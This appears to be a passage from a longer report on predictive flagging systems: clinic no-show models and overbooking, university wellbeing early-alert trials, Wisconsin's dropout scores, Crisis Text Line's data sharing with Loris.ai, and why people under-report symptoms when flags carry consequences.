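Schedule cost leaves out that wait, because it counts minutes in the waiting room but not weeks on a waiting list. In the invented session, double-booking got Ed an appointment that morning, and he might gladly accept a one-in-four chance of waiting half an hour for it. Dina took on the same risk without benefiting, because she would otherwise have had the slot to herself.

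In an American trial with 2,446 endoscopy patients, included in Oikonomidi and colleagues' review, researchers gave the extra places only to people who accepted the risk of a long wait or having to rebook. When a model gave a booked patient more than a 45% risk of a no-show, the researchers offered someone else a "fast track" appointment in the same half-day. Fast-track patients had no fixed time but were seen within two weeks, instead of the usual wait of more than 30 days. The odds of accepting were twice as high for African American patients as for white patients, so in this trial overbooking may have helped the group that it disadvantaged in Samorani and colleagues' study.

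The clinics ran about half an hour longer on these days. In a trial at an Italian scanning clinic, overbooking raised hourly revenue by 15%, and patients waited about six minutes longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Oikonomidi and colleagues rate the evidence on overbooking's effect on attendance as very uncertain. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites simulations in which prediction-based overbooking did better than random overbooking, but simulations usually assume that the predicted risks are correct.

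### When the missed appointment is for mental health

In mental-health care, a missed appointment can be a sign that someone is getting worse. A depressed person may be unable to face leaving the house, and someone with psychosis may stop coming during a relapse. *Targeted Outreach to Reduce No-Show Rates* (Dechasa, 2026) notes that people also often skip visits when their symptoms are manageable. A no-show model predicts only the absence, so it treats both kinds of patient the same.

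Flagel cites research on missed primary-care appointments in which patients who missed more were up to three times as likely to die, and more than eight times as likely if they had a mental-health condition. The comparison accounted for patients' other illnesses, but it cannot show that missing appointments caused the deaths, because people in danger may be less able to attend. Either way, a clinic has good reason to find out why such a patient did not come.

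Overbooking makes it easier for a clinic not to ask about a patient's absence. If Dina stays away as predicted, Ed takes the slot and the morning runs normally. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that overbooking does not help the patient who misses care. In mental health, even a correct flag can do harm if the clinic fills the slot and does not follow up with the patient who missed it.

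Oikonomidi and colleagues suggest that the right goal depends on the illness. A clinic where most people miss appointments because they have recovered can aim for early cancellations, while a clinic for progressive, disabling conditions may want to put attendance first. A service for severe mental illness is closer to the latter.

The Manchester-based researchers did their review to inform a decision about using Epic's model locally, but none of the eight trials took place in Britain and only one covered mental-health appointments. That trial, at an American health system, included 33,593 mental-health appointments as well as primary-care ones. Patients whose predicted risk of missing a mental-health appointment was above 21% got a second text message three days beforehand. The extra text reduced no-shows by 7% to 11% across the two kinds of care, with no sign that the effect differed by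 race.

Dechasa's much smaller project, at an American mental-health clinic for low-income adults, flagged one nurse practitioner's patients if they had missed at least a quarter of their past appointments. In two months of earlier records, the rule flagged 18 of 103 appointments, and patients attended 10 of those 18. If the clinic had double-booked all 18 appointments, 10 patients would have arrived to find that someone else had the same slot. The rule also failed to flag 11 of the 19 no-shows.

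Dechasa then phoned flagged patients before their appointments and offered to rebook them or switch to a video call. The no-show rate rose from 18% to 35%. The project had only 68 appointments in this period and no control group, so the rise may be unrelated to the calls. The calls reached only 35% of the patients, and patients whose illness is getting worse may be among the hardest to reach.

The clinic also ends therapy for people it cannot reach. After a patient has been out of contact for at least three months, a coordinator phones up to three times over four weeks and then sends a discharge letter. If the patient does not reply, the clinic closes the file. This procedure does not use a prediction, and it gives people months to respond. A clinic that used a no-show flag to discharge people sooner would give them less time. With Dechasa's rule, more than half of the flags in the earlier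 records were for appointments the patient kept.

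## University early-alert systems: flagging students for a wellbeing contact

Clinics that forecast missed appointments deal with people who have already asked for care, but universities use early-alert systems to look for students who haven't. These systems draw on records such as class attendance, library visits and log-ins to online course pages, and a flagged student usually gets a message about support. The systems predict low wellbeing or leaving the course, so a false positive is a flagged student who was fine or would have stayed.

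Many students in difficulty never contact a counsellor. According to the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, mental-health services know of only about a third of the people who take their own lives. James Newham and Peter Francis write in the Office for Students' *Mental health analytics* (2021) that about half of students with a mental-health condition do not tell their university.

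### The Northumbria pilot

Newham and Francis were describing a project led by Northumbria University in Newcastle and part-funded by the Office for Students from 2019 to 2022. DataIQ's *Academia embraces analytics to fight mental health* put its cost at £2 million. Northumbria was already using study records to predict who would drop out. To predict low wellbeing, it first needed to know how students felt, so it asked them to fill in the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire with five statements about the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a low score means poor wellbeing.

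The university combined the answers with more than 800 pieces of information from its own systems. According to UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, these included log-ins, card swipes at library doors and whether English was a student's second language. David Kernohan, in *Data can help predict where students are struggling with wellbeing*, also lists disability support, extenuating circumstances and time spent in care as a child. A random forest, the type of algorithm used in the Stockholm clinic's newer tool, learned which combinations went with low scores.

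The predictions appeared on a dashboard that only the counselling and mental-health team could open. The university hired an extra member of staff to review the list and decide whether to email a flagged student or arrange a phone call. Before the predictions were ready, the university had sorted students by their questionnaire answers. It offered one-to-one support to those at high risk, pointed those at medium risk to self-help materials, and invited the rest to workshops.

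The university sent 74,717 messages over the whole project. Students opened between 40% and 50% of them and clicked a link in at most about 3%, or about 2,200.

Jim Keane evaluated the pilot for Jisc, the non-profit body that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, in *The Office for Students (OfS) mental health analytics project*. He found the model could predict low wellbeing with 80% accuracy. How good that is depends on how many students have low wellbeing. In autumn 2024, 15.9% of the students in a later Northumbria trial scored below 50 on the WHO-5 at enrolment, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 84% of them. Low wellbeing may be more common later in the year. In the pilot, 6% of students had very low scores at enrolment, compared with 29% in the second semester, but only about 12% answered each of the later questionnaires, and distressed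 students may have been more likely to reply. Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher-education news site Wonkhe, thinks the published evidence does not show that the model can predict wellbeing accurately.

The pilot's other main result was a rise in demand. Jisc's *Data analytics predict student wellbeing and support intervention* reports a 50% increase in the counselling team's caseload. At a meeting recorded in Nottingham Trent University's *Wellbeing Analytics Roundtable*, the Northumbria team reported a 20% increase in self-referrals. The two figures may measure different things, and neither has a comparison group. The pilot also ran through the pandemic, when demand for counselling could have changed for many reasons. When UKAuthority covered the evaluation, nobody had released results on whether flagging students this way improved their mental health.

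Policymakers still supported the approach. A government taskforce wrote in its 2024 *Student Analytics Update* that it expected the evaluation to show that universities could predict wellbeing accurately. In Jisc's *Student analytics*, Edward Peck, then the government's student support champion, presented the pilot as best practice for other universities. His own university, Nottingham Trent, built a similar algorithm and found that its predictions needed to be more accurate.

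### The trial that compared two kinds of flag

Northumbria then tested its approach in a randomised trial with 13,122 students in autumn 2024. TASO, a British research centre that evaluates what universities do for their students, reports the trial in *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026).

The trial used a commercial system, not the pilot's model, to estimate each student's chance of continuing at the university from attendance, online activity, grades, submitted work and entry to buildings. In one group of 4,367 students, the university flagged anyone whose estimated chance was below 75%. In a second group of the same size, it instead flagged anyone who had scored below 50 on the WHO-5 at enrolment. Flagged students got an email about either counselling or SilverCloud, the self-help platform from the American 26-college trial. Unflagged students in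 both groups got a general email about support, and a control group of 4,388 got nothing.

Every student in the trial had both scores, so the researchers could compare the two methods, which mostly picked out different students.

| | Low wellbeing at enrolment | No low wellbeing at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the study records (1,268) | 261 | 1,007 |
| Not flagged by the study records (11,854) | 1,825 | 10,029 |

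As a sign of low wellbeing, the flag has a positive predictive value of 21% and a sensitivity of 13%. Of the 1,268 students flagged, 261 had low wellbeing, only a little better than the 200 or so expected from choosing the same number at random. The comparison is slightly unfair to the system, because the emails went out four to 12 weeks after students answered the questionnaire, and some flagged students may have become unhappy in the meantime. The system was also built to predict which students would leave, and students leave for many reasons. But a university that sends wellbeing messages to students who miss classes is assuming that absence and low wellbeing go together, and at Northumbria they were only weakly related.

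Students in the two emailed groups were not detectably more likely than the control group to refer themselves to counselling or SilverCloud, or to stay at the university. Among students with low questionnaire scores, the 692 who got a targeted email did not seek help significantly more often than those in the control group. The same was true of the students whom the study records had flagged.

The trial could have missed a small benefit because its groups had only 692 and 421 flagged students, short of the planned minimum of 1,000 each. Still, the result casts doubt on whether the emails caused the rise in demand during the pilot. Of the emailed students, 3.9% registered for counselling and filled in its intake questionnaire, compared with 3.7% of the control group. Without a control group, the university could have credited the emails with all 338 registrations. Just over half the students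 were returning, though, and some may have known about the service from emails in earlier years.

Students who had themselves reported low wellbeing paid more attention to the messages. When the email was about counselling, 8.9% of them clicked a link, compared with 1.9% of students flagged from their study records. Perhaps a message about wellbeing makes more sense to someone who has just told the university that they feel low.

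### Two trials based on attendance

The universities of East Anglia and Staffordshire ran trials at about the same time, and TASO (2026) summarises all three. The East Anglia trial included 3,631 students, and those who had attended less than 60% of their classes by week five got either the usual email of about 700 words or one of 100 words. More students confirmed that they had read the short email (28%, against 8% for the usual one), but it did not improve attendance. Every flagged student got an email, so the trial cannot show whether emailing them was better than not contacting them.

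Staffordshire did have a control group. It randomly split 2,277 first-year students in half, and students in one half got a notification on the university's phone app if their attendance over two weeks fell below 60%. The notifications had no significant effect on attendance, log-ins or use of support services, though an error meant that some students never got the second notification.

Both universities also tried to measure wellbeing, but too few students answered, including only eight at East Anglia. So none of the three trials can show whether the flags improved students' wellbeing. TASO recommends that universities consider testing a simpler approach, where they ask students about their wellbeing at enrolment and point those with low scores to support straight away.

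### Jisc's code of practice

The Northumbria pilot followed Jisc's *Code of practice for wellbeing and mental health analytics*. The code is voluntary, but Jisc developed it with help from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator.

Jisc treats consent as a suitable legal basis for tools that students choose to use, such as a wellbeing app. A university that wants to screen every student needs another basis, because some students will refuse. In its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), the ICO favours either the university's public duties or its legitimate interests, combined with a rule that allows the use of health data to safeguard people at risk. Jisc's code also mentions a rule on preventive medicine, but the ICO doubted that it would apply, because a medical professional would not usually be in charge. To rely on the safeguarding rule, a university has to show why asking for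 consent is impossible or unreasonable. That could be difficult for universities like Northumbria, where most students consented when asked. The university's best argument would be that the students who refuse may include some who most need help.

Before starting an early-alert system, the university should carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written account of the risks to students and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. Each data source needs a plausible link to wellbeing that the university can explain, not just a statistical correlation. Financial trouble has such a link, but some of Northumbria's 800 variables might not.

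Jisc recommends medical standards of confidentiality. Health professionals should oversee the system, although trained tutors can run it from day to day. The people who test the model must not see students' names, and counsellors must not see data that students gave only for testing. Students have a right to see what the university holds about them, but staff must first ask a health professional whether seeing it could cause serious harm. If a student objects, Jisc suggests leaving that student out.

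Before switching the system on, a university should also make sure it can help the students it flags. Northumbria's counselling staff told the trial's researchers that they could not meet more demand without more resources. At East Anglia, a member of staff wanted to raise the attendance threshold for flagging above 60%, but noted that this would give advisers more work. The threshold can depend on how many students staff have time to see, regardless of the students' risk.

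Jisc acknowledges that early-alert systems will make mistakes and asks universities to weigh false alarms against missed cases. It also suggests checking whether students flagged by mistake now need support, in case being flagged has harmed their wellbeing.

### What students think of the monitoring

The largest numbers come from Northumbria's enrolment screen. Of 28,379 students who enrolled online in 2020–21, 80% agreed to the use of their data to support their studies, but only 61% agreed to its use for mental health, a gap of about 5,400 people. In 2024 the gap was wider. Of 24,575 students, 87% agreed to the use of their data for study support and 61% to its use for mental health. Many students seem willing to let a university notice that they are falling behind, but not to let it draw conclusions about their state of mind.

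Consent rates are a rough guide to opinion, because some students click through an enrolment form without reading it. Consent varied between groups. In 2024, 56% of women and 50% of men agreed to everything the trial required. In the pilot, Black students were the ethnic group most likely to consent to mental-health analytics and least likely to complete the questionnaire.

The trials' researchers interviewed far fewer people. At Staffordshire they spoke to nine students, five of them from the group that could get notifications. The students found the messages supportive, and one said the notification made them want to attend lessons, but some found the app's display of their attendance confusing. Staff remembered one angry student who asked why the university was "watching me". At East Anglia, the researchers interviewed two students. One did not want to discuss personal struggles with a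 stranger, while the other liked the idea of "forcing a meeting" because many students won't seek help themselves. The Northumbria trial's researchers held a focus group with six counselling staff but did not interview students. Eleven volunteers cannot represent three universities, and students who resent monitoring or have stopped turning up are probably the least likely to give an interview.

Students can also act on their opinions in ways that spoil the data. Andrew Cormack, Jisc's chief regulatory adviser, told UKAuthority that if a university uses door swipes for a purpose students have not agreed to, they may start holding doors open for one another. The model would then record those students as absent. (The effect of such worries on people's honesty in questionnaires comes up again with Crisis Text Line.)

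### What a false positive can cost a student

Kernohan argues that wrongly flagging a student does little harm when it leads only to an invitation, because a student who feels fine will ignore the invitation. He is probably right about a single email, and missing a student in danger is much worse.

But students may not see the email as an invitation. One of Northumbria's counselling staff described a student who got messages about his attendance from an address called "student conduct". Another said that a wellbeing message can sound like "There is something wrong with you". Staff suggested that some students think any contact from the university means they are in trouble, perhaps because it did at school.

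A flag also creates a record, which can put pressure on staff to act. One of Northumbria's staff imagined having a list of 100 students who had ignored an offer of help, and wondered whether the team would then be "more culpable" if something went wrong. They feared chasing the same person for three years because they were scared to let it go. A student flagged by mistake in the first term could be on that list too. At Staffordshire, there was weak evidence that students who got a notification were more likely to reach a further stage, in which the university contacts persistently absent students more actively.

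Who can see the record matters as much as how long it is kept. At Northumbria, a wrong flag stayed within the counselling team. A university that sends flags to personal tutors would tell the people who mark a student's work that the student may be unwell. Disclosure to parents is harder to undo. Universities UK, which represents British universities, recommends asking students at enrolment to name a trusted contact for emergencies, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A student who names one is probably thinking of a real emergency. If staff phoned the student's family because of a wrong flag, they could reveal that the student is using counselling, or worry the family about an illness the student does not have.

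### Yale's leave policy

The most serious consequence for a student is having to leave the university. In November 2022, the campaign group Elis for Rachael sued Yale University on behalf of current and former students. The group formed after Rachael Shaw-Rosenbaum, a first-year student, died by suicide in 2021. The students alleged that Yale discriminated against people with mental-health disabilities and pressured them to withdraw.

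According to The Washington Times (2023), Yale students who refused to take voluntary medical leave could be forced out. Those who withdrew had to collect their belongings with a police escort and could not come near campus without the university's approval. The Independent reported the plaintiffs' complaint that returning was so hard that students had avoided taking leave when they needed it.

Yale settled in August 2023. The agreement, reported in the ABA Journal's *Yale and student group settle dispute over mental health needs*, lets students with urgent mental-health needs study part-time, at half the tuition fee if they arrange this at the start of a term. They can stay on leave for as long as necessary and return more easily, and police attend only when there is a danger to safety. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Yale had pressured anyone. In *At Yale a Surge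 of Activism Forced Changes in Mental Health Policies* (2023), Alicia Abramson, one of the two student plaintiffs, welcomed the changes but pointed out that "we had to sue them".

The dispute was about leave rules and did not involve a predictive model, but a flag brings a student to the institution's attention, and the institution's rules determine what happens next. At Northumbria, about four in five students flagged from their study records had not reported low wellbeing. If each flag leads to an email, the university sends about four unnecessary emails for every useful one. If each flag led to a meeting about medical leave, about four students who had not reported low wellbeing would have to defend their place for every one who had, and low wellbeing is not a reason to send anyone home. An unexpected message from the wellbeing team could also frighten away the students it is meant to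 reach if they believe they could lose their place by asking for help.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

British universities have used these flags for only a few years. The best-measured parallel is the longer-running Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which Wisconsin's state education department used from 2012 to 2023 to score pupils in grades 6 to 9, aged roughly 11 to 15.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave pupils a score from 0 to 100 for their likelihood of graduating within four years of starting high school, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, disciplinary records, race, and whether a pupil got free or reduced-price school lunches. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils with each name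 marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. When it predicted that a pupil would graduate, it was right 97% of the time. Both figures can hold because most pupils graduate. If one pupil in ten did not graduate on time, the system would have flagged about 29 of every 100 pupils, about 8 correctly and 21 wrongly. It would have missed only about 2 who did not graduate on time.

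The department deliberately set the system to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer pupils, as the reporter Todd Feathers explains in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*. That makes sense if a flag brings extra teaching and does the pupil no harm. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never told schools what to do with the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did with them.

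Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that the false-alarm rate was also 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils, than for white pupils. According to The Markup, the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

A gap like this can appear even when flags are equally likely to be correct in every group. Suppose 20 of 100 pupils in one group will not graduate on time, and 5 of 100 in another. The system flags 56 pupils in the first group and 12 in the second, and one flag in four is correct in both. In the first group, 42 of the 80 pupils who will graduate on time are wrongly flagged, or 53%. In the second, 9 of 95 are, or 9%. A group with a higher base rate has more pupils above any threshold, including many who will graduate on time. Using race as an input can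 widen the gap, since two pupils with the same marks and attendance may get different scores, as an Indigenous client and a White client with identical answers would in Saskatchewan.

### Did the flags change graduation?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the "high risk" label helped anyone by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for it (The Markup, 2023). These pupils are nearly the same in every other way, but only those on one side get the label. Comparing all flagged pupils with all unflagged ones would have been misleading, because flagged pupils were more likely to drop out to begin with. If schools gave labelled pupils more help and the help worked, pupils who narrowly received the label should graduate at a higher rate than those who narrowly missed it.

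The researchers did not find the jump they expected. Their results are consistent with graduation rising by a few per cent or not rising. This doesn't prove that extra help for such pupils is useless, since nobody knows how much the labelled pupils got. The method also gives little information about pupils far from the cut-off, whose teachers may already have known that they were struggling. But if the label did bring substantial help, its effect should have been easier to find in more than a decade of scores.

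Any harm from the label is just as hard to measure. The Markup concluded that the system may be lowering teachers' opinions of pupils of colour. Mia Townsend, who went to school in Milwaukee, learned about the system from a reporter. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), she describes her shock at "an algorithm using race to predict our future".

Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores from schools on 12 October 2023. In its letter to school districts, it said it did so to explore data tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils.

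The Berkeley researchers also found that the system ranked pupils by risk accurately. However, they argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools, districts and communities. A struggling school would get more support for everyone in it, and no teacher would receive a list with a child's name in red. Townsend similarly said that the state should use the data to improve places like the north side of Milwaukee, where she went to school, instead of labelling children as high risk.

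## Crisis Text Line: reusing what people wrote when they asked for help

Wisconsin scored pupils to help them, but the American charity Crisis Text Line let a company use what people in crisis had written to build software for customer-service departments. The charity runs a free, 24-hour service in which people text with trained volunteers, often about self-harm or suicide. By early 2022 it had held more than 6.7 million conversations, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

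### How the conversations reached a software company

Crisis Text Line first used old conversations to help new texters. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes a 2015 talk by Nancy Lublin, the charity's co-founder, who was its chief executive at the time. She said that the words "mg" and "rubber band" in a text were a 99% match for substance abuse, so the system would show the counsellor three nearby drug clinics.

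When more people wrote in than the volunteers could answer, Crisis Text Line used an algorithm to read the first messages and move the people in most physical danger to the front of the queue. A false positive makes other people wait longer, and a false negative leaves someone in danger waiting. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd (2022), a technology researcher who helped found the charity's board, explains that the warning signs in first messages are not always predictable and can be biased.

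From February 2016 the charity invited academics to apply for de-identified conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. Its website promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever." By 29 July 2017 that promise had disappeared from the page. Public records show that Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed in November 2017 and got a licence to use the conversations on 10 January 2018. Lublin ran both organisations. A former volunteer compiled these dates (Reierson, 2024, *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*).

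The board had turned down groups that wanted to buy the data outright. Lublin proposed that Loris sell training in difficult conversations to businesses. The charity kept a significant share in the company, which it hoped would one day help pay for the crisis service. In boyd's account, she voted for the plan because teaching more people a counsellor's skills might reduce the number in crisis. Loris was to have controlled access to de-identified data, and only to build models for this training.

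Loris's product became software that helps customer-service staff judge a customer's mood and word their replies. Loris advertised its connection to the charity, describing its technology as "drawn from analysing nearly 200 million messages". The arrangement was therefore public, but a person texting the charity in distress was unlikely to know about it. Reierson published an open letter about the charity's data practices in November 2021, and a Politico story on 28 January 2022 drew wide attention to them.

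### The charity's defence

At first the charity accused Politico of having "cherry-picked and omitted" information about its privacy policies, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. It said it had removed all personally identifiable information, that every texter received its terms, and that Loris had not accessed any data since the start of 2020.

The charity also cited outside support that did not concern Loris. The privacy group EPIC had called it a "model steward of personal data" in a 2018 letter, but EPIC (2022) replied that it had discussed only academic research with the charity and had not known about the commercial arrangement. The charity also pointed to *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, in which Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019) described its programme for academics. Many of these researchers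 sat on the charity's data ethics committee, and Eysenbach, whose journal published the paper, writes that the charity apparently did not consult them about Loris.

The charity ended the arrangement on 31 January, three days after the Politico story. Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, had demanded that it stop, and later asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how the charity obtained consent. The charity said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data. Dena Trujillo, its current chief executive, says the charity cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and never gained financially from sharing the data (Trujillo, 2025, *Response From Crisis Text Line*).

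Neither statement mentions the models Loris had already trained, and deleting the messages would not remove what those models had learned from them. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from online shops and other businesses.

### What the texters had agreed to

The charity sent a link to its terms in an automatic reply to each person's first message. People thinking about suicide therefore received the link after they had already asked for help, and the only way to refuse the terms was to stop texting. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, accepted that the charity might have legal consent but asked whether it had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". One board member, boyd, said that "A ToS is not consent" (ToS means terms of service), and she had told her colleagues to assume that nobody would read it.

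Even a texter who read everything could not have foreseen that Loris would get a licence to the data. According to Reierson, the terms gave the charity broad control of the data for any purpose, while its website ruled out commercial use. Some of the people who texted before Loris got its licence probably did so while that promise was still on the website.

WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* proposes asking whether a person would keep texting if the charity replied to their first message by saying that it would use the conversation to help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool. Many probably would, because they needed help and had nowhere else to turn, but that would not make it a free choice. Some texters were also children, as Reierson points out, and the rules for research on children are stricter.

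There are good arguments for using some data without explicit consent. Using past conversations to improve the queue algorithm may save lives, and a careful consent form could drive away someone in danger. University ethics boards also often waive consent for research on de-identified data. Eysenbach thinks the charity's main mistake was perhaps to promise never to share data commercially and then share it, assuming that people who accept research use would also accept business use.

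The charity has since put a short summary at the top of its terms, and people can have their data deleted by texting DELETE. It could also ask for consent to reuse in the optional survey it already offers after the conversation, when the question would not delay anyone's access to a counsellor. But if it treated silence as refusal, it would lose most of the data from people who skip surveys, who may be the most distressed.

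### Why removing names is not enough

A computer can remove names, phone numbers and addresses from a conversation, but the remaining details can still identify the person who wrote it. Suppose a teenager writes that she is the only girl on her school's wrestling team and that her father is the coach. Most people in her town could identify her from that sentence and then read the rest of what she wrote.

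Questionnaire answers can also identify people, because few people share an unusual combination of answers. Among the 1,673 students in the eBridge group, 51 were transgender or genderqueer and 52 were 31 or older, according to Cho and colleagues. If age and gender identity were unrelated, only one or two students would belong to both groups. A classmate who knew that such a student had taken part could find that student's row in a file without names and learn whether the student had attempted suicide.

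Common answers can also identify someone if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. If the answers split evenly and were unrelated, almost all of the 1,673 students would have a unique combination. In practice, more students would share a combination because some answers are related. For example, students who feel depressed also tend to sleep badly. But EngageTriBoost used 108 answers, far more than the 20 in this example.

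Identifying someone this way requires both the file and some outside knowledge, so limiting access helps. The charity's researchers and Loris could see only restricted data, and the researchers signed contracts that prohibited them from working out whom a record described. In boyd's view this was necessary because people might be identifiable even after the charity removed identifying details. Eysenbach notes that the size of the risk is often unknown and that many companies have no ethics board to assess it.

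EPIC objected to making money from the most vulnerable moments of people's lives, and better anonymisation would not answer that objection. It did not allege that Loris had identified anyone. Anonymisation can also reduce people's control over what they wrote, because when someone asks to withdraw a record, nobody can find the copies that no longer link to them.

### What the eBridge students feared

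Texters write freely, but a model that predicts engagement depends on people answering set questions truthfully. For their 2025 study of barriers, Cho and colleagues analysed eBridge students' messages to counsellors and their later survey comments, which show some of the reasons people might not do so. One student asked whether the information was confidential. Another thought the legal consequences of getting treatment were "far too risky for my goals", and the researchers say that fear of career damage made some students reluctant to be fully honest. A third, worried that an insurance claim would reveal their treatment to their family, wrote, "I don't want my parents to know."

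The researchers do not say how many students shared these worries. The remark about parents was about in-person treatment, so it is weaker evidence about questionnaires. But the most worried students are probably missing from the study. eBridge accepted only students who reported at least two risk factors, so a student with suicidal thoughts who denied their heavy drinking might not have qualified.

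### Do people report less when their name is on the form?

The best-known evidence comes from the US Army, which requires soldiers to answer questions about their mental health when they return from deployment. In 2008, Christopher Warner and colleagues invited 2,500 members of a brigade leaving Iraq to answer the same questions anonymously, and 1,712 did. *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the anonymous answers showed far more distress than the required ones.

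Two other military studies help to separate the effect of giving a name from the effect of possible consequences. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012), Fear, Seddon and colleagues gave British personnel in Iraq named and anonymous forms in turn, and promised that nobody would refer them for care or report their answers to commanders. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), 789 members of the US National Guard answered two questionnaires, knowing that one could lead to a referral and the other could not. PTSD in the table stands for post-traumatic stress disorder.

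| Group | Reported problem | Named, or could lead to referral | Anonymous, or could not lead to referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| US soldiers | Depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| US soldiers | Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| US National Guard | Suicidal thoughts | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| British personnel | Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| British personnel | Common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% (not significant) |

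Soldiers with symptoms may have been more willing to fill in Warner's anonymous survey, which would exaggerate the gap, but this cannot explain all of it. The survey identified about 207 soldiers with symptoms of depression or PTSD. The routine form went to 3,502 soldiers and identified 4.2%, which is at most 147 people. Even if every soldier who skipped the anonymous survey was well, the routine form missed about 60 people, provided that the anonymous answers were accurate.

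In the National Guard study, the same people answered two questionnaires, and some gave different answers on each. About 45 people reported suicidal thoughts only on the questionnaire that could not lead to a referral, and about 18 only on the one that could. Those 18 had no obvious reason to hide anything on the more private form, so their answers probably differed because of the wording or careless responses. If the same causes explain about 18 of the 45, fear of a referral would account for the other 27 or so. Everyone also answered the questionnaires in the same order, which may have influenced the answers.

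The British study found a smaller effect. Its PTSD result is based on 15 people with anonymous forms and five with named ones, and the difference in common mental disorders could be due to chance. The effect may have been smaller because the British forms had no consequences, whereas many American soldiers believed a worrying answer would delay their journey home. If so, people's expectations about what their answers will lead to matter more than whether their name is on the form.

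Anonymous answers are not necessarily more truthful than named ones. *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms* cites research in which anonymity inflated scores or made people feel less responsible for their answers. Fear and colleagues think under-reporting on named forms is more likely than exaggeration on anonymous ones, because nobody gains by exaggerating anonymously.

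### Answering to stay below the threshold

The study closest to a flagging system is Knorr and Ammerman (2025), *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*. The researchers asked adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts to rate those thoughts on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If someone answered 3 or higher out of 5 on a question about wanting to die or taking their own life, a researcher phoned them within 12 hours. Participants knew about these calls from the start.

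Of the 94 people who answered a follow-up survey, those who remembered having suicidal thoughts during the study often said they had hidden or under-rated them. The survey listed fear of the police, fear of being forced into hospital and not wanting a call as possible reasons. An earlier study that Knorr and Ammerman cite also found that participants commonly under-reported suicidal intent to stay below the level that would trigger contact.

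The result relies on people's own recollections, and there was no comparison group whose answers had no consequences. But it shows a particular problem for a service with a known threshold, because the people nearest the threshold can avoid a flag by changing one answer.

The calls may have helped. When someone's thoughts were worse than usual, their next rating rose less if a researcher had reached them than if not. But a person who had just had a call might have understated their next rating to avoid another one, so it is hard to tell whether the calls worked.

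### Would an engagement flag have the same effect?

If people expect to be flagged, they may answer less openly, which could make the model less accurate and their care worse. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for a model that predicts engagement. Most of the evidence concerns soldiers or suicidal thoughts, where people fear losing their careers or their freedom. A flag that leads only to a reminder to log in is much less frightening.

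*Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* reports an experiment on how privacy awareness and trust in privacy affect what university students disclose. The four groups' scores on a two-question depression test did not differ significantly. But the students were mostly healthy, and this was an online study, so their answers would probably not have led a counsellor to call them.

Students may still not be able to tell a reminder from something worse. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* hesitated to tell her university counsellor about her suicidal thoughts because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". People who use online services have more reason for doubt because companies such as BetterHelp and Cerebral have used intake answers for advertising.

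Less open answers would not always make the predictions worse, because a model learns from the answers people give, whether or not they are true. If students have always understated their drinking and still do, the link between their answers and their log-ins may stay the same. The model gets worse if people learn about the flag after its training and start to answer differently, which would be another cause of the drift seen in Saskatchewan. Models that rely on log-ins and time spent, as Baee and colleagues' did, are less exposed to this, although people can change their behaviour too.

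The harm to care is more certain because it does not depend on a model. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire gives the clinician no reason to ask about them. NEJM Journal Watch reports an estimate that a quarter of people who attempt suicide had not disclosed suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire at earlier visits. Researchers interviewed 26 such people, and some said they had feared that the clinician would overreact, for example by immediately suggesting hospital. Others first had the thoughts after the visit, while drinking or taking drugs, so an honest answer would not have revealed them.

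People also often conceal problems for reasons other than flagging. In two online surveys in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, more than a third of people who had been suicidal had not told their clinician. Embarrassment was the most common reason for withholding this or other serious problems, and it would remain even if a service stopped flagging people.

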